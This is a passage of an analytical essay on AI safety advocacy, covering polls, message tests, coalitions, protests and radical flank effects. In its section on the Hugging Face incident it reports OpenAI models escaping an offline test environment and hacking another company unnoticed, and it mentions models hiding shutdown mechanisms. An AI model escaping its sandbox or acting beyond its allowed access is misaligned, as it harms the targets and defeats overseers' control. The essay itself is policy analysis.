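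In April, only 6% of the senior congressional staffers surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

Data centres did better in November than those staffers had expected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac University, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address".

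### How much support a ban has depends on the alternative

Even public opinion is harder to measure than a headline figure suggests. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which the institute made 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels choose between pairs of policies. One policy would have banned companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is close to what PauseAI wants.

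| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters prefer a ban, and an opponent that 21% do. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to overstate support because some respondents agree with almost anything. Many of the 82% presumably thought mandatory standards would be enough to keep AI under control.

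These results favour Encode, which asks for standards, over PauseAI. Most voters already dislike the idea of leaving AI unregulated, so PauseAI must persuade them that testing and safety rules would not be enough.

### Why an unseen danger is hard to organise around

The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford, who studied the peace movement of the 1980s, argued that a frame has to name a problem, a culprit and a remedy, and also give people a reason to act themselves. Someone can accept that AI companies are building systems they cannot control, and that governments should stop them, and still see no reason to join a campaign.

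Opponents of a data centre have a site, a date for the permit hearing and neighbours who already know one another. Campaigners against loss of control over AI have none of these. They would also struggle to show supporters that they were succeeding, since success would mean a catastrophe didn't happen.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers three psychological explanations for why warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI self-improvement feels unrealistic. They also remember and respond to information better when they can relate it to their own lives.

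Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that these mechanisms apply to AI messages. The first has the weakest support, since Many Labs 4, a large project that repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death, found little evidence of the original effect. The third has more support in their data. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the open letters of 2023, whereas searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots. Search volume is volatile, though, and people who look up a shocking story may forget it within weeks.

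The nuclear freeze campaign seems to contradict this, because it drew huge crowds to oppose a war that had not happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in the early 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

### What the message tests found

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often scored about zero.

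Messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was worst or second worst in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show whether any of them is persuasive in absolute terms. A respondent who found all 18 messages alarming would still have had to put some of them last. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also pull down a theme's average. The mental health theme would have scored about zero without a line about a chatbot therapist who made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore".

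Jobs may also be a weaker theme for campaigners than its top ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

In summer 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In the first, in late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

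For the second round, in August, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Participants in the first round had treated catastrophic risk as conjecture, but now it seemed plausible to both sides.

Engagious credits the Hugging Face story, but it also changed the script in other ways. The second version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. The researchers also don't report how many people took part. The finding is worth testing in an experiment that changes only the story.

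Engagious also found that first-round participants supported all six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted these measures more readily than the general idea of "more regulation."

None of these tests measured action. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded only which messages people found compelling. In October 2026, when nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, about two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's office. Social Change Lab calls this the "mobilization gap" in a funding proposal on Manifund. It proposed experiments that would also count actions such as signing a petition or joining a group, but has not yet published results.

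### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics argue that talk of hypothetical future dangers, including extinction, draws attention away from harms that AI companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers and reinforcing discrimination. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors made this argument after the open letter of March 2023.

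Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, people were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

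So worrying about extinction does not seem to make people worry less about other harms from AI, at least after they read a few headlines. But Bender and Gebru were also worried about journalists, legislators and donors, whose time and money are limited. A survey of the public cannot show whether a senator with one afternoon for AI would spend it on extinction or on hiring software.

### What nuclear accidents changed

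The political scientist Thomas Birkland pointed out that officials and the public learn about focusing events at almost the same time. But how people interpret these events depends on how they are framed. In October 1966 part of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit, and the press paid little attention. Gamson and Andre Modigliani later pointed out that no organised opposition then existed to offer an alternative to the prevailing account of nuclear power as progress.

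By 1979 there was a movement against nuclear plants, and an accident could become national news. On 28 March, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. That September, nearly 200,000 people protested against nuclear power in New York.

After the Three Mile Island accident, policy changed most where somebody already had the power to act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for nearly a year and tightened its safety rules. The nuclear companies set up their own body to inspect one another's plants, since an accident at one company's plant could now damage them all. Congress did much less, and the House of Representatives rejected a temporary ban on construction permits that autumn. In Sweden, opponents of nuclear power had been asking for a referendum on it, and within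 about a week of the accident the Social Democrats dropped their objections to holding one.

Chernobyl, in April 1986, was far worse, but its effects also varied widely between countries. Italian citizens could already force a referendum by collecting signatures. They voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country had shut its few reactors by 1990. West Germany's Social Democrats came out in favour of a phase-out within months, but they were in opposition, and a phase-out law did not pass until 2002. France kept building reactors. Governments quickly agreed on two treaties that committed them to report nuclear accidents and help one another afterwards, but neither limited reactors.

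These cases are famous, so they probably overstate how often accidents change policy. They still suggest that accidents mostly speed up proposals people have already prepared, and that cheap proposals pass first.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, 2026). The models escaped from an offline test environment, reached the internet and used a previously unknown security flaw to get into Hugging Face (Perrigo, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, 2026). OpenAI's staff had not told them to do this and did not know about it for several days. The company said it expected such attacks to become more common (Rowe, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different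 AI company*, 2026).

This event was much closer to what AI risk advocates had predicted than lost jobs or chatbot-related suicides were. But it was a poor focusing event in some respects, because nobody died or had to leave home, and television had no wreckage to film. Three or four weeks after the disclosure, most of the people in Engagious's second round had not heard of it.

The industry also had its own account ready. Within a week, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many of them had also signed a letter urging the government not to ban models that anyone can download. Safety advocates drew the opposite lesson from the break-in, because people can strip the safeguards from downloadable models, and many in the field thought these models were only three to six months behind the ones that had escaped.

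It is hard to find a change in public opinion after the incident. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development but not stop it. But Trippenbach and colleagues had already put concern about loss of control at around 60% in polls from 2023 to 2025. In June 2026, before the disclosure, 84% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents agreed that the risk was serious and that Congress should ensure it was addressed. With agreement already so high, an incident could change salience more than opinion. Detecting that would have required asking the same salience question before and after July, but the polls from May and October used different questions.

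АПН's *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026), a Russian news digest, reports that by 24 July, three days after the disclosure, Democrats and Republicans in Congress were backing a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI companies to shut down or restrict their models. The department could issue an order after a loss of control that killed at least ten people or caused more than $100 million of damage, or after a model tried to hide its shutdown mechanisms. Three days is very little time to draft a bill and find sponsors in both parties, so the work had probably begun before the disclosure. The Hugging Face incident would not have met the bill's test for deaths.

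Congress had passed no binding rules on frontier AI by early December, and the September accord was voluntary. The response to Three Mile Island was different partly because in 1979 a regulator could stop issuing licences on its own authority. In 2026 no American agency licensed AI models, so officials had to rely on other tools, such as export controls. A federal AI regulator would therefore be worth having before the next incident, even if it did little in its first years.

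### Which danger to put first

Campaigners who lead with catastrophe can argue that people's fears determine which remedies they ask for. A parent who worries about chatbots wants age checks, and a truck driver who worries about his job wants to keep it or be paid for losing it. Neither has much reason to want companies to stop training larger models. Only the possibility of losing control of AI explains why ordinary safety standards might not be enough, and a campaign to halt training has to make that argument.

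Average scores are also a poor guide to recruitment. PauseAI needs a few thousand committed members more than it needs mild approval from everyone, and the message that most people rank last could be the one that makes a small number join. That message may also have become more believable since Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test, because the Hugging Face incident happened nine months later. Finally, if a group mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs, opponents can accuse it of hiding its real aims.

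Advocates who lead with present harms can argue that legislators won't defy a rich industry over an issue that voters rank near the bottom. Lost jobs and harm to children already have victims who can testify. Trippenbach and colleagues add that the remedies for present and future harms often overlap, because outside audits, testing before release, legal liability and whistleblower protection could begin as responses to suicides linked to chatbots and later apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a lasting environmental agenda. Engagious's finding that people backed safety rules without fearing catastrophe also supports this approach.

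Trippenbach and colleagues accept that this strategy could stall. Legislators might pass an age limit for chatbots and consider the matter closed, or the more popular issues might take over the campaign. That risk seems worth taking for Encode, which already wants audits and whistleblower protections, but much less so for PauseAI and Stop AI, which want training to stop.

Engagious recommends combining both approaches by starting with jobs, data centres and children, then telling the Hugging Face story, explaining the larger danger and proposing specific rules. This sequence might suit an advert or a town hall speech, but nobody has yet shown that it makes people act. The Future of Life Institute could have tested something like it in its $8 million advertising campaign by showing different adverts in similar towns and counting the letters each town sent to Congress.

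## Coalitions: broad alliances and narrow ones

A campaign group can focus on some of AI's dangers, such as job losses, harm to children or catastrophe, if other groups take up the ones it leaves out. Coalition partners keep their own identities, so each can give its members whatever reasons they find convincing. But partners who want the same thing for different reasons may want to stop campaigning at different points.

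### Three ways of joining forces

In a merged movement, several causes adopt one platform and their members come to think of themselves as one body. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a coalition, because the partners have given up their separate identities, as America's two union federations did when they formed the AFL-CIO in 1955. A standing alliance keeps the partners separate but has a name, regular meetings and usually some staff. A one-vote pact commits the partners only to a single decision, so it can include people who oppose each other on almost everything else.

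Groups that organise one protest together make a short commitment. In their research review *Social movement coalitions* (2017), Van Dyke and Amos call such an alliance an event coalition. According to the Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), alliances built around one issue may need little shared belief and work best when people have to mobilise quickly.

### What brings groups together and drives them apart

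Many coalitions depend on a few people who have contacts in more than one organisation. Past cooperation and the connections of five activists explain which groups joined Win Without War, a coalition against the American invasion of Iraq. In Berlin, feminist groups never supported a strike by day care workers, because they were busy with other issues and had no members close enough to the strikers to argue their case. Van Dyke and Amos, who give both examples, think the importance of such bridge builders is hard to overstate.

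A common threat also helps coalitions form. AIDS and the rise of the Christian right led American gay men and lesbians to work together more closely than before. But a coalition that forms against a threat can lose members once the threat seems to have passed. Many Democrats left the anti-war movement after their party won the White House in 2008, although American troops were still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

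Poor groups gain most from sharing resources, but they can't spare people for meetings, so coalitions form more often when money is plentiful. A rich partner can also change what a poor one asks for. The Ogoni people of the Niger Delta mainly wanted autonomy, but they talked about pollution instead to win the support of Greenpeace and other international organisations. A neighbourhood group that took help from the Future of Life Institute to fight a data centre might likewise talk less about noise and more about superintelligence.

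Coalition partners need to agree on more when they work together closely, such as by meeting often and writing joint plans. In the late nineteenth century, American farmers, temperance campaigners and a consumers' league all campaigned for pure food. The farmers feared big business in the East, the temperance campaigners thought bad food gave people a taste for alcohol, and the league thought women had a duty to protect the household. Haydu concluded that this variety of reasons helped broaden the coalition. By contrast, a formal anti-war coalition in the Netherlands argued so much about strategy and framing that it struggled to mobilise people.

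A partnership can also break up when the partners can no longer avoid a subject they disagree on. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, worked with the National Organization for Women against sexual and domestic violence. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in 1973, Feminists for Life found it increasingly hard to find partners. For an AI coalition, that subject could be what happens after a pause. Some partners would let companies resume under rules that protected workers, while others would let nobody resume until scientists had shown they could control the result.

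### Do broad coalitions win?

The evidence on results is thin, but it suggests that broad alliances do better than narrow ones. Paul Almeida compared campaigns against free-market reforms in five Latin American countries and found that they did better where activists had built broad coalitions. In one case, telecommunications unions joined students, teachers, environmental groups, church parishes and peasant federations, and together they could disrupt the whole country. A study of American campaigns against hospital privatisation reached a similar conclusion.

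All of these campaigns were trying to stop something. People can oppose the sale of a hospital without agreeing on how to run it, but a coalition that wants a new law has to agree on what the law says. The studies are therefore better evidence that broad coalitions help to block things than that they help to pass laws.

Van Dyke and Amos acknowledge that researchers know much more about how coalitions form than about whether they win. The effect of coalitions is hard to measure because nearly every movement contains them, which leaves few movements for comparison, and because campaigns that look likely to win attract partners more easily. In a comparison of 14 protests, turnout was higher when one organisation led the planning and the others concentrated on getting people to attend.

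### Unions and environmentalists

The long, uneasy partnership between American unions and environmental groups is a good comparison for AI campaigners, because there too one partner's remedy could eliminate the jobs of the other's members.

The alliance between labor unions and environmental groups began well. The United Auto Workers helped pay for the first Earth Day in 1970. Three years later, environmental groups backed an oil workers' strike against Shell over health and safety, since the same chemicals threatened refinery workers and families living nearby. In 1999, union members and environmentalists marched together in Seattle against the World Trade Organization, which the unions blamed for lost jobs and the environmentalists blamed for weakening conservation laws.

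Obach studied a standing alliance of this kind, the Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network, which lasted ten years. The unions supplied its support staff and means of communication. As the members got to know one another, they began to act on issues they had never taken a stand on, which is roughly what advocates of a wider AI movement hope for. Then the resources declined, and ideological differences and poor communication also contributed to the network's end. Obach also argued that American government discourages such alliances by handling labour and the environment in separate policy arenas.

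In 2006 the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, and the United Steelworkers founded the BlueGreen Alliance to promote jobs in clean industries. Its partners later disagreed over Keystone XL, a pipeline that would have carried oil from Canada to the United States. Environmentalists wanted to stop the pipeline, and the Laborers' International Union expected its members to build it. The union left the alliance in January 2012. Everyone involved still supported green jobs in general, but that wasn't enough to keep the union in the alliance when a victory for environmentalists meant less work for its members.

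Environmentalists and unions did better when they could get job provisions written into law. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave larger tax credits to clean energy developers who paid prevailing wages and hired apprentices, so unions had a direct stake in building wind and solar farms.

Data centres could divide unions as the Keystone pipeline did, because building them employs many electricians and builders. Nurses and writers may have good reasons to want fewer data centres, but an electricians' union probably won't. A freeze on training frontier models would divide unions less, unless it also stopped data centre construction.

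### How climate change became a party issue

In 1990 Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act with large majorities in both parties, and a Republican president signed the changes. In the late 1990s, a little under half of Republicans and about the same share of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans. The Inflation Reduction Act passed without any Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits.

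Environmentalists' alliance with the left may not fully explain their failures, because they also failed when they allied with large companies. The companies and environmental groups jointly promoted a plan to cap greenhouse gas emissions, which became a bill in 2009. It passed the House with eight Republican votes but did not pass the Senate. The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that it failed because its backers had bargained among insiders and had too few organised supporters around the country, while Tea Party activists were threatening Republican politicians with primary challenges. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks had also spent years attacking climate science.

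On this reading, the opposition did more to polarise climate politics than the choice of allies did. But once a party opposes a cause, allies from the other party make it harder to win back that party's supporters. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who started out in environmental policy, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that AI campaigners had to avoid the same polarisation "at all costs".

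### Anton Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025 Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, urged donors and policy organisations to stay away from movement building. His argument comes to this:

1. Too few people will join a movement over loss of control or misuse alone, so organisers must also draw on anger about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies.
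2. Members commit themselves to particular demands and feel betrayed when these change. Useful demands on AI safety have to keep changing because the technology does.
3. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so leaders have no agreed measure with which to justify a new demand.
4. More popular causes will therefore take over the movement.
5. The public already favours regulating AI, and politicians respect this support because it looks spontaneous. If funded organisers are known to have cultivated part of it, opponents will dismiss all of it as astroturf.

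He concludes that a movement would probably fail to deliver good safety laws and would damage the support that already exists. Moderate groups would also take the blame for protesters' excesses.

To illustrate the second premise, Leicht points out that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, which is almost exactly what the open letter of March 2023 asked for, would now have an unworkable demand. For the third, he compares AI with road safety, where campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone accepts road deaths as the measure. He also considers Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand. In his view, AI safety had no demand that large, only modest ones such as transparency, which do not rally anyone.

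That last point quickly became outdated. In 2026 campaigners rallied behind a freeze or a ban on superintelligence, and both demands are large and easy to understand. A demand as general as "freeze AI" also survives changes in the technology better than a numerical threshold does, because it leaves the hard question of what exactly must stop to whoever writes the law.

### What his critics reply

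Da Rui and Fournes, who lead PauseAI, report that a member of the European Parliament told them she agreed with them but could not act without public support. A poll showing that most people want regulation would not have helped her much, because she lacked people who would do something about it. This is a good answer to Leicht, who thinks politicians care about organised supporters mainly as a sample of the wider public. Politicians can get a better sample from a poll, but only organised supporters can show that people will turn up, and their turnout is still informative when a donor has paid for their transport.

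Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab disputes the claim that a varied movement must drift. She told Transformer that climate campaigners use very different tactics, from shareholder activism to local protest, but hold together because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. Warming can be measured, however, so her example doesn't refute Leicht's third premise. Rogers wondered whether people worried about AI could ever agree on a single goal, and suggested that the groups meet regularly to look for one. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, a report for Social Change Lab, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) describe a small field split between concern about present harms and concern about extinction.

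De Simone has a simpler solution. PauseAI US accepts people with any worry about AI, as long as they support its proposals. Like the pure food campaign, it requires members to agree on the demand but not on their reasons for supporting it. This works only while members who joined over jobs or data centres still think a pause is the right response.

Others want to go much further. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people), Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have power of their own. He would put people AI has already hurt at the centre of the coalition, because he expects them to fight hardest. The podcast host John Sherman told Transformer that AI safety is a set of islands that needs an ocean to connect them.

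Some people who fear extinction from AI strongly oppose broad alliances. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor grasp of the problem would swamp an alliance with wider anti-AI groups. His example was data centres' water use, where the two sides can't agree on the facts.

A parent who commented on Leicht's essay objected on moral grounds that no small group in San Francisco should decide who gets to talk about AI risk. Leicht could accept this and still advise donors not to fund a movement.

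### The pact against the moratorium

Supporters of broad and narrow coalitions can both claim the best-known victory, the Senate's removal of the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Leicht argues that popular opposition, voiced by the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, succeeded because supporters of the moratorium could not deny that it was genuine. He thinks the industry could have exposed safety groups if they had been cultivating the populist right beforehand. He concedes that PauseAI took part, but says its contribution was tiny next to Bannon's.

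Leicht's explanation probably gives spontaneity too much credit. The opponents also included state attorneys general and Republican governors, who are hardly grassroots and had an obvious interest in keeping their own powers. Senators could listen to their governors without believing there was a popular uprising.

The opposition was a pact for a single vote. Bannon's followers, Democrats who wanted rules on robocalls, and groups worried about catastrophe agreed that the states should stay free to act, but not on what the states should do. They had no obligation to cooperate afterwards, and when Congress discussed federal rules in 2026, it passed none. The case fits Almeida's work and the hospital studies well, because here too a broad coalition blocked a proposal.

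### The October walkout

The National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October 2026 was a much more ambitious attempt to build a broad alliance. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), it spanned 50 American cities and college campuses. The organiser, Irreplaceable, first listed 18 partner groups and later 22. The list includes the climate groups Sunrise Movement and Climate Defenders, the union National Nurses United, racial justice and immigrant groups such as 18 Million Rising and Make the Road States, and Stop the AI Race, which campaigns on AI risk.

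The shared demand was for a freeze, which AI risk advocates wanted, so in one sense the wider movement had adopted their cause. Irreplaceable also opened its case with warnings of extinction from people at Anthropic and OpenAI before turning to jobs, the climate and surveillance. Leicht had expected the wider movement's causes to take over AI risk advocacy instead.

The protests gave him more support. In San Francisco the placards included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported a demand for greater public oversight alongside the freeze. Speakers there were due to talk about jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-area college students to participate in nationwide demonstration* (2026).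 KQED said the freeze was meant to give the public and Congress time to set guardrails. A partner who mainly wanted rules on jobs or water could accept an end to the freeze once Congress had passed them, long before Stop the AI Race would be satisfied.

Irreplaceable's broad alliance drew about two dozen people to its protest outside OpenAI. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, had reported the same number at a narrower protest in the city on 17 September. Irreplaceable had one group plan and the others recruit, the arrangement that worked best in the study of 14 protests. Still, this was one site out of 50, and students may have turned out in larger numbers on campuses.

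Irreplaceable's list leans heavily to the left and includes no obviously conservative organisation, although more than half of Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The organisers may have called the people they knew, as bridge builders do. The anti-war movement's experience suggests that if members come to see the problem as Republican politicians and their friends in Silicon Valley, many may leave once Democrats are in power, regardless of what AI laboratories are training. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* drew support from a wider political range, including unions and Christian leaders, but signing a statement takes much less commitment than joining a walkout.

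### Two marches in London

In February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug held a joint march of about 300 people through London. The marchers Transformer's reporter asked had not followed that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and he concluded that the invitation had reached well beyond people who keep up with AI news. By the end of the year, each group was leading its own march.

PauseAI's march went from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November. The group wanted a moratorium on the most advanced AI until there were verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Two weeks later, on 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led the March Against The Machines along much the same route. They wanted state controls on the expansion of AI and data centres.

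The second march was open to anyone with concerns about AI, but the form on Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered a choice of climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. Someone whose main worry was extinction would have had to tick "Other", though one placard at the march read "Stop AI before it stops us".

| Protest in 2026 | Main demand | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
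| London, February: PauseAI and Pull the Plug | A pause; citizens' assemblies | About 300 |
| San Francisco, March: Stop the AI Race | Companies commit to pause if their rivals do | A few dozen to a couple of hundred (Transformer) |
| San Francisco, 17 September: Stop the AI Race | An end to the AI race | About two dozen (Torrez) |
| San Francisco, 20 October: Irreplaceable and partners | A freeze while the public and Congress set rules | About two dozen (KQED) |
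| London, 21 November: PauseAI | A moratorium on the most advanced AI | About 1,000 (Mills) |
| London, 5 December: Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | State controls on AI and data centres | Hundreds (Mills) |

*Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, an article in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS, also puts attendance at PauseAI's London march at about a thousand and says that most of the marchers were young. Both reports may be repeating the organisers' estimate. The March figure for San Francisco is too vague to show whether turnout was poor or respectable, which makes an organiser's claim of a record hard to check.

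In London, the march with the narrower demand drew the larger crowd, which counts against the view that only a broad message can attract a big turnout. But PauseAI had an unusually favorable autumn. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Without that surge, the two marches might have been about the same size.

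Fear of extinction seems to produce very committed recruits. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (2026) profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold to work on AI safety and volunteer for PauseAI. A broad coalition would have to give someone like her a reason to stay when it focused on other issues, such as copyright.

### Does organised support look fake?

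Leicht was right that opponents would call the protests fake. In September 2026 Eastman's article on protests in San Francisco, at OpenAI's office in Bellevue and in Poland was headlined *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. Transformer reported that the investor Marc Andreessen has called such efforts propaganda fuelled by "unaccountable dark money".

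A volunteer who marches with a group that publishes its accounts is not strictly astroturf, even if a donor paid for her T-shirt. But Leicht worries that such support can look like astroturf, and politicians with no time to read the accounts may well judge by appearances.

So far there is little sign that the charge has done much damage. In May 2026, after PauseAI had been organising in public for three years, Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to require yearly AI audits. In late September, just after the article about a manufactured panic, most Americans still thought that AI was developing too fast. These facts don't show whether a senator's staff now discard letters that look organised. Researchers could test this by sending matched letters to legislative offices, some mentioning a campaign group and some not, and comparing the replies.

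### Narrow groups instead

Leicht's alternative is a mixture of groups that each speak for one constituency, such as young people, workers or artists, on its own issue. His model is Encode, which combined its standing as a youth organisation with work on laws against sexual abuse images of children. Since nobody would see such groups as mainly about AI safety, their mistakes would not reflect on safety organisations.

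Encode's record since then partly supports him. It co-sponsored SB 53, which passed in California but demanded far less than the vetoed SB 1047. Narrow coalitions are not guaranteed to win either. In Britain, five organisations representing authors, illustrators, musicians, photographers and actors published a joint report on AI in January 2026. That June, according to The Freelance's *No means no* (2026), the MP John McDonnell, who works with the journalists' union in Parliament, said that campaigners were not getting very far in securing firm commitments to legislate.

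McCoy replies to Leicht that Congress will write AI laws for whichever constituencies turn up, and will leave out safety advocates' concerns unless they organise a constituency too. A group that represents illustrators has no reason to ask for limits on frontier training, though politicians sometimes add them anyway. A reader commenting on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* pointed out that Bernie Sanders's bill for a moratorium on data centres would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against existential risk from AI. The export ban is evidence against the claim that popular causes push safety out, although it came from one senator who already worried about extinction.

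Leicht's plan also has a weakness by his own standards. If the same few safety donors fund all dozen narrow groups, a journalist who finds out will have a stronger case for calling them astroturf than for calling PauseAI astroturf, because PauseAI is open about its goal. The groups could reduce that risk by publishing their donors and raising most of their money from the people they claim to represent.

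## Radical flanks: what the studies found

A campaign group has no control over who campaigns for the same cause outside its coalition. When protesters glue themselves to a road to demand climate laws, the public's reaction also affects Friends of the Earth, even if it had no part in the protest. The sociologist Herbert Haines named this the radical flank effect in the 1980s.

### What makes a group radical

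Haines's encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* treats radicalism as relative. A group counts as radical if relevant audiences find its aims, language or tactics less legitimate than those of neighbouring groups. It can therefore become moderate without changing, as the NAACP did when more militant black organisations appeared.

Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, point out that a group can be radical in its methods, in the size of the change it wants, or in its rhetoric and unwillingness to compromise. A group can be radical in one of these ways without the others, as when a charity politely campaigns for an end to all meat eating.

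Disruption is different from violence. People who sit down in a road disrupt traffic but do not attack anyone. Chenoweth and Schock call an action nonviolent if it neither harms nor threatens anyone's physical well-being. By that definition, wrecking an empty building site is nonviolent, though many people would disagree. Researchers also define violence differently, which makes their results harder to compare.

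Psychologists offer two accounts of how a radical group could change people's opinion of a moderate one. In a *contrast* effect, someone who has just read about activists pouring blood on meat lorries finds a peaceful animal welfare group more reasonable than she otherwise would. In an *assimilation* effect, she thinks of both groups as "animal rights people" and likes both less. Both effects can occur in the same person, so a study may find no change because they cancelled out.

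Radicals can also affect moderates without changing public opinion. Officials who want to end a crisis may negotiate with the moderates, or they may respond with policing and laws that restrict everyone.

### Who paid the civil rights moderates

Haines tested the idea on the American civil rights movement in a 1988 book, which Morgan (1990) reviews in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. Haines ranked seven organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) and collected figures for their outside income from 1952 to 1970. If black militancy had frightened off white donors, the moderates should have lost money.

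The outside income of moderate civil rights organisations generally rose from 1957. After 1965 the income of the two most radical organisations, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' funding.

Morgan notes that 46% of the income figures are estimates or missing. Haines did not explain how he chose the seven organisations, and although his argument relies partly on the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, neither is among the seven. Chenoweth and Schock object that money is only a means, and that a movement can attract plenty of it and still lose. Jenkins and Eckert's work on channelling found that funders mostly preferred moderate groups, so the figures may reflect the preferences of a few foundations more than those of the white public.

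Haines also looked at the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which Congress passed during a racial crisis and which met demands that moderates had been making for years. He inferred that officials faced with a choice between radical and moderate demands took the moderate ones.

The dates fit this argument poorly. The Black Panther Party was not founded until October 1966, and the Watts riot in Los Angeles began five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act. Haines could point to earlier unrest, such as the riot in Birmingham, Alabama, in May 1963, a month before President Kennedy proposed the civil rights bill. But thousands of peaceful marchers had filled Birmingham's jails in the same weeks, and one case is not enough to tell whether the riot or the marches moved Kennedy.

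Other historical studies suggest that moderates can influence the outcome. Chenoweth and Schock cite research on the Texas women's movement, in which moderates won over politicians partly by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. In the American anti-abortion movement, moderate groups could benefit from other groups' extreme language but had to separate themselves from groups that used violence.

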